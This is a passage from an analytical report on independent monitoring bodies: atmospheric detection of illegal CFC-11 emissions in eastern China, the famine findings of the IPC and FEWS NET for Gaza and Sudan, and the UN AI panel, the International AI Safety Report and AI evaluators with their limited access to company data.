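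The atmospheric evidence that China was a major source came a year after the first paper, in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019). The study used two stations close enough to record individual plumes of pollution. AGAGE's station is at Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Japan's National Institute for Environmental Studies runs the other on the island of Hateruma. Distance matters because the signal becomes more diffuse the further it travels, as Rigby told the science magazine Eos.

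Instruments at such a station record a steady background level of CFC-11 in clean ocean air and a spike when the wind has passed over a source. Scientists use weather data to work out where the air in each sample had been over the previous days, and how much a given area of land could have contributed to it. They start with a guess about where the emissions are, such as an even spread over the land, and adjust it until the modelled concentrations match the readings as closely as possible. This is called an inversion because it works backwards from concentrations to emissions. Many maps of emissions can fit the readings about equally well, so the total for a large region is more reliable than the figure for any one town.

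The increase came mainly from in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Scientific Assessment Panel's later *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) put the rise in eastern China at 7,000 ± 4,000 tonnes a year, or 60 ± 40% of the global increase. Eastern China could therefore have been responsible for nearly all of the increase or for well under half. Nobody has located the rest. The two stations provide little useful information about western China, and many other parts of the world had no suitable station.

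The two studies shared some authors, including Rigby and Montzka. But the second used different stations and a different method, so a faulty NOAA instrument could not have produced the spikes in Korea.

### The official finding and China's response

In November 2018, the Protocol's members expressed "serious concern" in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/3*. They asked both panels for reports and asked every country to make sure its ban was working, but did not name China. A year later, in *Decision XXXI/3*, they asked any country that discovered it had exceeded its limit to explain the circumstances.

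The science panel's report was more direct. In it, Chipperfield and colleagues attributed a large part of the increase to eastern China and said several lines of evidence pointed to new production rather than leaks from old foam. Montzka and Rigby, who had made the original findings, were co-authors, as was Bo Yao, a Chinese scientist. Independent scientists reviewed the report twice. It gave the finding official standing, but it appeared only in 2021, after emissions had already fallen.

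Only China could close the factories, and it reacted cautiously at first. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, reported in 2018 that Chinese delegates could not confirm EIA's calculations. Officials had investigated nineteen foam manufacturers and found one using CFC-11, with six investigations still open. After Rigby and colleagues published, China Daily quoted an official reply that stressed the "great uncertainty" about the amounts and locations. The uncertainty was real, as the panel's own margins of error show, but China acted despite it.

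UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019) gives the Chinese government's own account of its response. The government demolished two secret CFC-11 plants in July 2018, one behind a seafood-processing workshop in Liaoning province, and destroyed a third in May 2019. Officials inspected 1,172 companies in the second half of 2018 and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan for using CFC-11. The following summer they inspected another 656 and sent samples from 37 for further testing. The government also stationed supervisors at all sixteen plants that produced carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. This was probably a better use of inspectors than searching for workshops, because a small CFC-11 plant is easy to hide but still needs a supply of carbon tetrachloride.

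Officials found about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11 at the three plants, whereas the atmospheric estimate for eastern China was an extra 7,000 tonnes of emissions a year. The comparison is inexact because plants may sell CFC-11 as soon as they make it, but the inspection results alone would have made the problem look tiny.

The networks also provided the best evidence that the problem had largely stopped. Global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000, between 2018 and 2019. Emissions from eastern China in 2019 were about 10,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 average, give or take 3,000. Both declines came before the coronavirus pandemic slowed industry. The readings from Korea and Japan came from stations China did not control, so they were more convincing to a sceptical government than China's own announcements of successful raids would have been.

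Exposure probably helped end the cheating, but some of the decline may have started earlier. Factories that make CFC-11 can also release carbon tetrachloride and another banned gas, CFC-12. Eastern China's emissions of these gases began to fall in about 2016 and 2017, which suggests that production was already declining before the first paper appeared in May 2018. Foam made with CFC-11 releases the gas slowly, so CFC-11 emissions would have taken longer to fall.

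The damage was fairly small. Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 had escaped by the end of 2019, and that this would delay recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years for the global ozone layer and 0.5 to 3.1 years for the Antarctic ozone hole. The ranges are wide mostly because it is uncertain how much CFC-11 old foam was leaking anyway. Foam made with the illegal gas will keep leaking for years.

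This case is a weaker test of a monitor's resistance to pressure than the disputes over Iran or the IPCC's timetable. The known producers were illegal businesses, and the Chinese government could close them without admitting that it had broken the treaty itself. China Daily reported that officials had uncovered fourteen CFC-11 cases between 2010 and mid-2018, so they already knew that an illegal trade existed. A government that had ordered the production, or whose most valuable companies depended on it, would have had much more reason to fight the finding.

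### What the wind does not reveal

Even a hostile China could not easily have prevented the discovery, because the scientists ran their instruments in places such as Hawaii, Jeju and Hateruma. They needed permission to work there, but they did not need China's. Nuclear inspectors in Iran lack this advantage when they want to know how much uranium is in a tunnel. Monitors of AI power would rarely have it either, since most of what they need to know cannot be detected from abroad.

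The method was slow, however. Emissions began to rise in 2013, but the public didn't learn of it until 2018, partly because scientists had to distinguish a real increase from the effects of a few years of unusual winds. In 2016 a cautious scientist could still reasonably have attributed much of the slowdown in CFC-11's decline to the weather. In 2019 governments asked the science panel for ways to tell them about suspicious signs earlier. Earlier warnings would be useful but would also produce more false alarms.

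Detecting a discrepancy also doesn't guarantee that anyone will resolve it. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that the Protocol also controls, and scientists measure more of it in the atmosphere than countries' reports can explain. The Ozone Secretariat reported that governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 were still discussing the gap. They encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily and asked the science panel for more analysis.

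Another limitation is the coverage of regional monitoring, which NRDC described as reaching only North America, Western Europe and East Asia. If the secret factories had been in a region with no station downwind, scientists would still have noticed the global slowdown in CFC-11's decline, but would have had great difficulty finding the source.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Enhancing the regional atmospheric monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol* (2026) identifies ten locations where stations would fill the largest monitoring gaps. The five priority locations are in southern Asia, South-East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East and South America. A station can cover an area extending roughly 500 to 1,000 kilometres from it, which may change with the seasons. To test a site, staff would first collect air in flasks twice a week for about six months. They might install continuous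 instruments only after six months to two years of sampling, so a new station would not close a gap quickly.

By July 2026 Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam had formally expressed interest in exploring the idea. Experts had also consulted India and Saudi Arabia, but neither had formally expressed interest. A neighbour could sometimes host a station instead, and the list of suitable locations for southern Asia includes Bangladesh. But a large country's emissions may not be measurable from a willing neighbour. In such cases, scientists would need the consent of the country whose emissions they wanted to measure.

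Some money is available for new stations. The Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries comply with the Protocol, agreed in June 2026 to support pilot projects. Refindustry, a trade publication, gives the amounts as $9.25 million for three pilots and $1.8 million for continuous monitoring. For comparison, governments agreed in Kigali on $695 million for the fund's work in 2027–2029. They did not agree on arrangements for potential host countries, so they adopted no decision on expanding the network.

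The existing networks also both depend on US government money. NOAA is a US agency, and NASA has long paid for some of AGAGE's stations and much of its scientific work, although Britain, Australia, South Korea and others also contribute. US budget cuts could therefore weaken both networks at once, just as they threaten the climate record. In July 2025, NRDC warned delegates of looming cuts to staff and budgets at both agencies, according to IISD, which publishes the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* reported in September 2026 that the Antarctic ozone hole had been among the smallest in decades, but that the World Meteorological Organization feared losing the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery.

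The official assessments depend partly on the same two agencies, NOAA and NASA, which are among the sponsors of the latest one, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Some diversification is under way. Europe has funded a new calibration centre, where scientists can check that instruments in different countries agree, and China is preparing another. After the CFC-11 affair, China also planned its own monitoring network, with measurements due to begin in 2022. Its readings could help locate future sources if China shares them and scientists can still compare them with readings from outside the country.

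## Famine: what happened when a funder could silence one of the monitors

US budget cuts threaten the networks that measure the ozone layer, and in famine monitoring the US government has already silenced a monitor. In December 2024 it asked the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which it funded, to withdraw a warning about Gaza. The next month a new administration stopped the network's work. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC, not to be confused with the climate panel, the IPCC), a separate body that the US government did not control, kept publishing.

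### How analysts decide that a famine is happening

The IPC, the central body in this field, is a partnership of UN agencies, charities and regional organisations that grew out of work in Somalia in 2004. It sorts hunger into five phases: None, Stressed, Crisis, Emergency and Catastrophe (IPC, *Gaza Strip*, 2026).

A single household can be in Phase 5, but an area is in famine only if it crosses three thresholds. At least 20% of households must face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of young children must be acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 must be dying each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease. If analysts have clear evidence for two of these and can reasonably infer the third, they may classify the area as in "famine with reasonable evidence". This weaker standard is useful in wars, when deaths are often impossible to count.

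In most countries, a national working group weighs the evidence and tries to agree on a phase for each area. A government ministry usually leads the group, which includes UN agencies and charities. Governments often dislike the word famine, partly because it may frighten investors. The most serious findings therefore go to a Famine Review Committee of outside experts who took no part in the original analysis.

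The IPC Famine Review Committee's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2025) lists four ways a review can start: the national group finds a famine, the national group cannot agree whether there is one, the IPC's central staff see evidence above the thresholds, or one of the IPC's partner organisations asks for a review. A government can make the committee's work difficult but cannot block a finding, whereas a few governments can stall the IPCC.

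### An American second opinion

The US government created FEWS NET in 1985, after famines in East and West Africa. Contractors ran it with money from the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Its analysts combine crop reports, market prices and satellite images, and they often predict major crises up to nine months ahead. They call their analyses "IPC-compatible", meaning that the analyses use the IPC's scale and thresholds but do not need a national working group to agree.

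The two bodies checked each other in public in 2024. FEWS NET's *Gaza Strip Targeted Analysis (May 31, 2024)* (2024) judged it possible that famine was under way in northern Gaza, where the network had no operational presence. The IPC Famine Review Committee's *FEWS NET IPC-Compatible Analysis* (2024) reviewed that analysis and did not find it plausible, because the evidence was uncertain and did not converge. Both documents came out on 4 June, so readers could compare the arguments.

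The committee had concluded that it could not tell whether there was a famine. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank critical of the IPC, nevertheless headlined its summary *Expert Panel Rejects Claims of Famine in Northern Gaza* (2024). FDD also pointed out that in March the same committee had projected a famine there by the end of May. According to the UN (2024), the amount of food entering northern Gaza had steadily increased after that projection, contrary to the committee's assumptions. If a famine warning leads someone to let food in, it will look like a false alarm afterwards, and critics can cite it against the next warning.

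### The withdrawn alert

On 23 December 2024 FEWS NET warned that a famine was unfolding in North Gaza under a near-total Israeli blockade. It expected two to fifteen people a day to be dying of starvation and related illness by early 2025. The range was wide because nobody knew how many people remained in the area. The famine threshold is two deaths a day per 10,000 people, which means two deaths a day if 10,000 people remained and fifteen if 75,000 did.

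Jack Lew, the US ambassador to Israel, called the data "outdated and inaccurate" the next day. He put the remaining population at 7,000 to 15,000, while FEWS NET had used 65,000 to 75,000. AP's *Aid Groups Express Concern as US Says it Pushed Retraction of Famine* reported that USAID had seen the alert before publication, raised the discrepancy and asked FEWS NET how it affected the forecast. FEWS NET had written that its assessment would hold even if only 10,000 people remained.

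USAID's question was reasonable. Aid groups said only about a dozen lorries of food and water had got through since October, but that would be seven times as much per person for 10,000 people as for 70,000. However, USAID then asked the network to withdraw the alert, and it did. Al Jazeera's *Retraction of US-Backed Gaza Famine Report Draws Anger, Scrutiny* (2024) quotes a note on the network's website in which the network promised a new version in January.

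The Famine Review Committee had also doubted FEWS NET's evidence in June, but it had published its reasons beside the analysis it rejected. In December the objection came from FEWS NET's funder, which was also Israel's closest ally, and the alert was taken down before any independent expert had reviewed it. Readers could not tell whether the alert was wrong or the funder just disliked it. FEWS NET could publish without the IPC's permission, but it could not keep the alert up against its funder's wishes.

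The committee had issued its own alert in November, which USAID had no power to withdraw. It warned of a strong likelihood that famine was imminent in parts of northern Gaza.

### Five months offline

FEWS NET then shut down because President Trump's administration froze most foreign aid in January 2025, not because of Gaza. On 27 January, Chemonics, the contractor that managed the network, received an order to stop work. Eco-Business' *Global hunger monitor faces 'large gap' after US aid cuts* reported that the website went offline two days later. Tanya Boudreau, who leads the team that integrates and analyses the network's information, told Michigan Public (2025) that it was "the first and only time that we've been offline".

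Parts of the network restarted in April, and the website returned at the end of June. According to Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID's flagship famine warning system, is back online*, the network had published one report in the meantime, and its management was moving to the State Department. FEWS NET described the gap as "a brief pause in services".

Aid agencies lost forecasts that they use to buy and ship food months before people run out. In the BBC's *US system predicting global famine offline amid Trump freeze*, Dave Harden, who oversaw the network at USAID during a 2016 food emergency in East Africa, said the network had allowed his colleagues to place supplies in Ethiopia in advance. Later forecasts may also lack data that the network failed to collect in early 2025, since analysts judge a price or a harvest by comparing it with previous ones.

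Israel began blocking humanitarian aid to Gaza in March 2025, while the network was offline, so the IPC had to assess the consequences largely without a second opinion. A warning from contractors working for the US government would also have been harder to dismiss as UN bias, although Lew's statement suggests that some people would still have tried to dismiss it.

### The famine finding of August 2025

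On 22 August 2025 the committee concluded, with reasonable evidence, that there was a famine in Gaza Governorate, the district that includes Gaza City. The IPC estimated that 514,000 people were in Phase 5. The committee expected famine to spread to two more districts, Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis, by the end of September. It thought conditions in North Gaza were similar or worse but did not classify that district because it had too little evidence.

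The evidence on food was the clearest. Interviewers had phoned randomly chosen households in July and completed 1,004 interviews, about half of them in Gaza Governorate, where 36% of households reported very severe hunger.

Surveyors normally measure malnutrition by recording the weight and height of a representative sample of children. Nobody could do this in Gaza, so the committee used the arm measurements that clinics and aid programmes take when they screen children. The IPC's cut-off for famine is 30% of children malnourished when analysts compare weight with height, but 15% when they use arm circumference, because the arm test usually identifies fewer children. In Gaza Governorate, the share of children malnourished by the arm test had passed 15% and was doubling about every four weeks.

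For deaths the committee had no usable survey of the weeks in question. It inferred that the threshold had been crossed.

Israel asked the IPC to retract the finding, Reuters (2025) reported on 27 August. The IPC refused and published a reply three days later. In September, COGAT (the Israeli body that controls the flow of aid into Gaza) and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) responded with their own report.

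The IPC does not seem to have changed its rules to reach a famine finding, though it was often accused of doing so. Alex de Waal, a leading scholar of famine, told the BBC that the thresholds had not changed and that arm measurements were standard practice where fuller data were missing. The committee had used arm measurements in every analysis of Gaza since October 2023, and the IPC cited precedents from South Sudan and Sudan in its reply.

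The objection to the 15% cut-off is more serious. Under the IPC's own rules, passing 15% is not enough to classify an area as Phase 5 rather than Phase 4. Analysts also have to consider how malnutrition measured by arm circumference compares locally with malnutrition measured by weight and height, and no survey from Gaza showed this. The committee relied on a 2019 paper in which surveys from the Middle East found 1.9 times as much malnutrition by weight and height as by arm circumference. Dividing 30% by 1.9 gives almost 16%, close to the cut-off. Israel National News reported the Israeli argument that the IPC's own data implied a cut-off of about 23% for the region. The screening data for Gaza Governorate, which ended in July, may have been below that cut-off. But if malnutrition kept doubling every four weeks, it would have risen from 15% to 23% in about two and a half weeks, and so would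 probably have passed even the Israeli cut-off by 22 August, when the committee announced its finding.

The critics' best argument is that reported deaths were far below the famine threshold. In mid-August Gaza's health ministry, which Hamas runs, attributed about six deaths a day to malnutrition across the whole territory. The threshold for Gaza Governorate alone would have been 100 a day, even if only half a million people had lived there. FDD (2025) added that the ministry had reported only 66 such deaths from the start of the war until June 2025, then more than 133 in July alone, without naming the dead. COGAT said that most of the people whose cases it could examine had other illnesses.

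The committee gave reasons to think the ministry was missing most of the deaths. Many people died at home, and doctors recorded an injury as the cause of death even when the patient was too malnourished to recover from it. Earlier surveys had also found far more deaths than the ministry had counted. As for the other illnesses, sick people are often the first to die when food runs short. These are good reasons to expect a serious undercount, but they do not show that it was large enough to account for the difference between six and a hundred. The committee rightly warned against treating missing data as an absence of deaths, but missing data is not evidence that the deaths occurred either.

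The committee based its forecast on a curve fitted to three months of screening data, and expected more than half the children in Gaza Governorate to be acutely malnourished by the end of September. According to the IPC's later figures, the number of children entering treatment across Gaza peaked at nearly 17,000 in August and then fell. This suggests that the curve was a weak basis for a forecast, but it does not show that the August finding was wrong, because admissions partly depend on which clinics are open and Israel let in more food under international pressure.

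Outsiders cannot settle the argument by checking the data, because the committee receives raw data in confidence. Its report calls the two main household surveys "Source 1" and "Source 2" without naming the organisations behind them. This secrecy may protect staff in a war zone, but sceptics have to trust the committee, as outsiders have to trust the IAEA about secret tips.

The evidence of extreme and worsening hunger was strong, but the formal classification depended on an estimate of deaths that reasonable experts could dispute. Much of the uncertainty came from a lack of access, which Israel controlled. A company that refused to let evaluators examine its AI systems could likewise complain that their findings were speculative.

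The IPC Famine Review Committee returned to the criticisms in December 2025, in *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025). By July 2026, nine months into a ceasefire, the IPC found no famine anywhere in Gaza and put all five districts in Phase 3. A survey in June had found so little acute malnutrition among children that four of the five districts fell into the lowest category. COGAT rejected this analysis too, saying that it ignored Israeli data and was meant to justify "a predetermined narrative" (Halabi, 2026, *'Severe conditions in Gaza'?*). But a body set on accusing Israel would be unlikely to have reported so much improvement, and the committee had listed COGAT's figures for food deliveries among its sources in August 2025.

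The improvement may not last. In October, DeHahn (2026) reported in *Famine warnings return to Gaza* that bakeries were closing because too little flour was crossing the border.

### When the monitored government walks out

Sudan's army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, have been at war since April 2023. In August 2024 the committee found a famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in North Darfur. FEWS NET had analysed the camps in the area separately, and the committee reviewed its work alongside that of Sudan's national working group. The government had a seat in the working group, so FEWS NET gave the committee a view that did not depend on that group reaching agreement.

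On 23 December 2024, the day FEWS NET issued its alert on Gaza, Sudan's army-led government suspended its participation in the IPC. In *Sudan drops out of hunger-monitor system on eve of famine report*, Abdelaziz, McNeill and colleagues quote a letter from the agriculture minister accusing the IPC of "issuing unreliable reports that undermine Sudan's sovereignty and dignity". The IPC was about to report that the famine had spread, and it published that finding the next day anyway. Dabanga's *Famine declared in five areas of Sudan as govt withdraws from IPC* reports famine in five areas, a risk of famine in seventeen more, and at least 638,000 people in Phase 5.

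The foreign ministry called the report "essentially speculative" and said the IPC team lacked up-to-date field data, according to Darfur24. JURIST's *Sudan rejects IPC famine report backed by UN* (2024) reports a further complaint that the IPC should have consulted a government team before publishing. The IPC team did lack this data, but the government had itself restricted aid agencies' movements during the war.

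After the government walked out, the committee still confirmed famine in two cities, El Fasher and Kadugli, in November 2025. But losing the national group makes such findings slower and easier to attack, because local officials know the area and hold data that outsiders lack. The December 2024 report could classify famine only where reliable data existed, so a government that keeps surveyors out can reduce the number of famines classified even if hunger doesn't ease.

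### How separate the two monitors were

FEWS NET and the IPC had different funders but were not fully independent of each other. FEWS NET is one of the IPC's partners, and both use the same scale, so a badly chosen threshold would mislead both. Each reads the other's work, and the committee's sources for August 2025 included a FEWS NET update from June. Both also draw on household surveys by UN agencies such as the World Food Programme, whose largest donor has long been the United States. A cut in American aid could therefore silence one monitor and leave the other with less data to analyse.

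The committee's independence from the IPC has limits too. IPC staff chair it and help write its reports. One of its members in 2025, Nicholas Haan, had helped create the IPC.

Still, the two did not simply repeat each other as the credit rating agencies did. Each used its own analysts, and the committee rejected FEWS NET's conclusion in June 2024, though agreeing would have been easier. The most harmful dependence was FEWS NET's on its funder.

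That dependence continues. FEWS NET has published nothing on Gaza's hunger crisis since autumn 2025. NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (August 2026) reported that FEWS NET had also stopped covering Somalia, Yemen and Afghanistan, all countries where the administration had cut aid. About 6.5 million Somalis were short of food at the time. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former USAID official who now leads Refugees International, said continued reporting would have meant "documenting the damage of their own decisions". The State Department replied that coverage had always varied with need, cost, access and "policy priorities".

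Several organisations, including the Rockefeller Foundation, protested. On 31 August the State Department said that reporting on the three countries would resume in September, but it made no such promise about Gaza.

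## AI: the UN scientific panel, the International AI Safety Report and the evaluators they rely on

Famine analysts lose data when a government keeps them out of a war zone, but people who monitor AI have little to begin with, because most of what they want to know is inside private companies that seldom have to share it. By 2026 two central bodies were nevertheless publishing regular assessments: a United Nations scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit in Britain. Both take much of their evidence from a few outside organisations, which rely heavily on what the companies choose to disclose.

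### Two assessments that share a chair

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General set up an advisory body on AI, which recommended creating a scientific panel. Governments endorsed the idea in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. Costa Rica and Spain then led negotiations over the panel's terms, which The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls arduous. The General Assembly established the panel in August 2025, in resolution 79/325, and appointed its 40 members in February 2026.

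The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, as co-chairs. The panel (2026) published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, within four months of its first meeting. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. According to the panel's page on its *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

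Governments at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, asked for the other assessment, which Bengio also chairs. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in February 2026.

| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military | New risks from the most capable general-purpose AI |
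| Experts | The General Assembly appoints 40 members for three years | Bengio leads a team of more than 30 writers |
| Money and staff | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund give money or help in kind; a UN office coordinates the secretariat | Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat |
| Role of governments | They appoint the members but do not approve the text | They nominate advisers, who give technical feedback only |
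| Review | Members reach a broad consensus; wider consultation follows the preliminary report | Specialists, the nominated advisers, companies and civil society groups comment on drafts |
| Speed | Annual reports, with short briefs in between | About a year from planning to publication |

Governments cannot edit the UN panel's report or the International AI Safety Report, as delegates to the IPCC can edit its text, but they have not committed themselves to either report. American support looks especially weak. Bengio and colleagues list China, India and Saudi Arabia among the countries that nominated advisers, but not the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based. The UN panel has two American members, but like all its members, they serve as individuals.

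Neither body seems to have faced a serious attempt to stop a finding, so for now their arrangements are the best evidence of their independence. The UN panel's secretariat says the panel could not have done its work without its four donors. Relying on four donors is safer than relying on one, as FEWS NET does, and none of the three governments among them leads the world in AI, so they have less to fear from the findings than the United States or China would. However, their gifts are voluntary, and a donor can stop without explaining why. The International AI Safety Report depends more on a single government, because most of its secretariat works for Britain's institute.

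The two assessments are also not fully independent. Two of the UN panel's members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. The panel cites that report for some of its most important statements, including that assurance about the safety of leading models largely depends on developers' goodwill. A warning that appears in both may therefore not be independent confirmation. Bengio's double role probably helps the two teams avoid duplicating work, but discrediting Bengio would damage both assessments.

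### What the UN panel reports about concentration

The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* describes computing power, data and engineering talent as concentrated in "a handful of firms in a handful of countries". At several stages of the supply chain, one company has at least 80% of the world market. These companies include TSMC, Nvidia and ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In each of the markets for high-bandwidth memory, cloud computing and paid access to AI models, the three largest suppliers have a combined share of over 60%.

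The panel counts 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. Private companies produced 91% of that year's notable models, so they made many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the largest known clusters of AI chips, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%.

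The panel says dominant companies could charge high prices and gain undue influence over their regulators. It also says that if AI shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, governments that depend on taxing wages could run short of money. The panel goes further in its executive summary, warning that concentration "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability".

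The panel names companies and countries. This is more direct than much of what governments approve at the IPCC, where delegates deleted figures that only grouped countries by income. But the panel's figures, like those from Stead and Hobbs, mostly show who has acquired power rather than how they have used it.

Resolution 79/325 also restricts the panel's work to "the non-military domain", although control of military AI may be one of the most direct ways to gain power over other people. If a government used AI to build an overwhelming military advantage, the panel would have no mandate to report it, even though it is the UN's only standing body for assessing the technology.

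The International AI Safety Report does not fill the gap. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope for 2026, partly to complement the UN panel. A foreword by India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, lists concentration of power among the challenges the report reviews, but the chapters on systemic risks cover labour markets and human autonomy.

### Where the figures come from

The figures for computing power come from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They searched company announcements, existing lists and the web for large clusters of AI chips and recorded about 500 from 2019 to early 2025. They added up the theoretical maximum speed of the clusters in each country.

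Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. They found about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. The dataset lists the supercomputers that researchers could find, but the UN panel's executive summary calls them "the world's top 500 AI supercomputers". The main text refers more carefully to the largest *known* clusters.

If the data captured 15% of the world's capacity and China had 30% of the rest, China's true share would be about 28%, almost twice the published figure. Pilz and colleagues think their country shares are broadly right because they checked them against other data, and only a very strange pattern of omissions would remove the American lead. But they acknowledge that adding a single system could significantly change the distribution. They also could not tell whether an apparent jump in China's share, to about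 40% in early 2022, was real.

The figures were for March 2025, so they were sixteen months old when the panel published them. The performance of the leading machines had been doubling every nine months, and at that rate it would have more than tripled by then.

Pilz and colleagues chose not to compare individual companies because their data covered some much more fully than others. Anyone tracking AI power would want that comparison. The country shares are a poor substitute, because a cluster in one country may belong to a company from another and serve customers in a third.

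The panel cites Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, for the number of notable models. Stanford HAI got its numbers from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a list of notable models. Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand, for reasons such as record performance, historical significance or many citations. Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census, and that a model can count for more than one country if its authors work in several.

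The panel's numbers do not match the ones it cites. Stanford HAI gives 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones for 2025, while the panel gives 59 and 35. The panel may have used a later count, because Epoch AI keeps adding models to its list and Stanford HAI used the list as it stood on 12 February 2026. The United States leads in both counts, and the share from private companies is the same. But a government that wanted to discredit the panel could exploit such a discrepancy.

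Counting models is a rather weak way to measure power, because a company that released one extremely capable model would rank below a company that released three ordinary ones. OpenAI had 19 models on the list for 2025, Google had 12 and Alibaba had 11.

The panel took its revenue figures directly from Epoch AI. A chart shows five AI developers with combined revenue of $73 billion a year, of which Anthropic and OpenAI earned $72 billion. The other three are xAI, Mistral and Z.ai. The chart omits whatever Google, Microsoft and others earn from AI, which makes AI revenue look more concentrated than it is. Anthropic and OpenAI were also private companies at the time, so outsiders could not check their revenue against published audited accounts.

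The panel also gives firmer figures for capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, which are listed companies and must report it to their investors. It observes that this spending is consistent with an American share of about 75% of computing power. This gives the estimate some support, because financial accounts are a different kind of evidence from announcements of new clusters. But Epoch AI compiled the spending figures too, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* lists it as an affiliation for three of its four authors.

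The market shares come from a 2025 paper by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, rather than from Epoch AI. Even these figures depend on what one measures. The panel lists Nvidia among the companies with at least 80% of a market, whereas Stanford HAI puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing capacity at just over 60%. Both could be right, because Google has made many chips for its own use, and market shares count only chips that are sold.

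An error in Epoch AI's data could still reach Stanford HAI, the UN panel and anyone who quotes them, and readers might mistake the repetition for independent agreement. Stanford HAI also lists Epoch AI among the sources for its chapter on government policy, and one of the writers of the International AI Safety Report works at Epoch AI. But Epoch AI publishes much of its data, so outsiders can look for mistakes, which they could not do with the World Bank's *Doing Business* rankings.

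Checking cannot recover what companies never disclosed, and they have been disclosing less. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer reveal the size, training data or training time of several of their largest models. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Epoch AI can sometimes estimate the computing power behind a model from its hardware or test performance, but these estimates are less certain than disclosed figures. A company that omits a number from an announcement usually breaks no rule, and few people notice, whereas the gap was obvious within days when Russian nuclear-test monitoring stations stopped sending data to Vienna in 2019.

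### The evaluators and their access

Other monitors test the models themselves. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, distinguish between levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator uses a model much as a customer would and studies its answers. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the model's internal workings, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and sometimes retrain it. Evaluators need some of this deeper access to search for abilities or behaviour that a model does not show in ordinary use.

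Governments fund AI safety or security institutes in Britain, the United States, Japan, Canada, Singapore and elsewhere. The British and American institutes have jointly evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some laws now require disclosures, but the UN panel says government experts still mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

Governments can also change what an institute is for. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both changes show that a new minister can redirect an institute without anyone else's consent, though neither proves that anyone suppressed a finding.

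The institutes formed an international network in November 2024, without China. Scholefield and colleagues note that China had no single official institute as of early 2025, though five Chinese institutions together did similar work. They also write that relying on the network is difficult because an institute may get the deepest access only to models from companies in its own country, so members would have to accept one another's results. For example, an official in Singapore could not repeat an American test that required a security clearance.

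This arrangement is reasonable for finding out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, since the government has good reason to want a true answer. It is much less suitable for tracking power, because the institute with the best access to a country's strongest models works for the government that would gain most from controlling them. The institute might warn ministers that a company was becoming too powerful, but it could hardly be a credible judge of whether the ministers themselves were becoming too powerful.

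Private evaluators can speak more freely, though they have less right to inspect AI systems. METR, an American non-profit, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete by themselves, and the UN panel uses its results to show how fast agents are improving. METR has said that it relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free use of their models. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could deny it early access to the company's next model.

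Epoch AI has had closer financial ties to a company it assesses. OpenAI paid for the original version of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of mathematical ability, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. This became widely known only after OpenAI announced a record score on the test in December 2024. Epoch AI said it would hold back some problems as a check, and there is no sign that the scores were false. The UN panel uses FrontierMath as evidence of progress, reporting that the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The credit rating agencies also took money from the businesses they graded, but on a far larger scale and as their normal source of income.

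Universities produce a huge amount of research but have similar trouble with access. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, received over 25,000 submissions in 2025. Yet *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) points out that there is very little evidence even on basic questions such as what people use large AI models for. The AI companies have this information in their records. The paper also argues that policymakers have too few reputable bodies to interpret the research for them, although it makes sense to have fewer of these bodies than organisations that produce evidence.

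### How quickly the panel can respond

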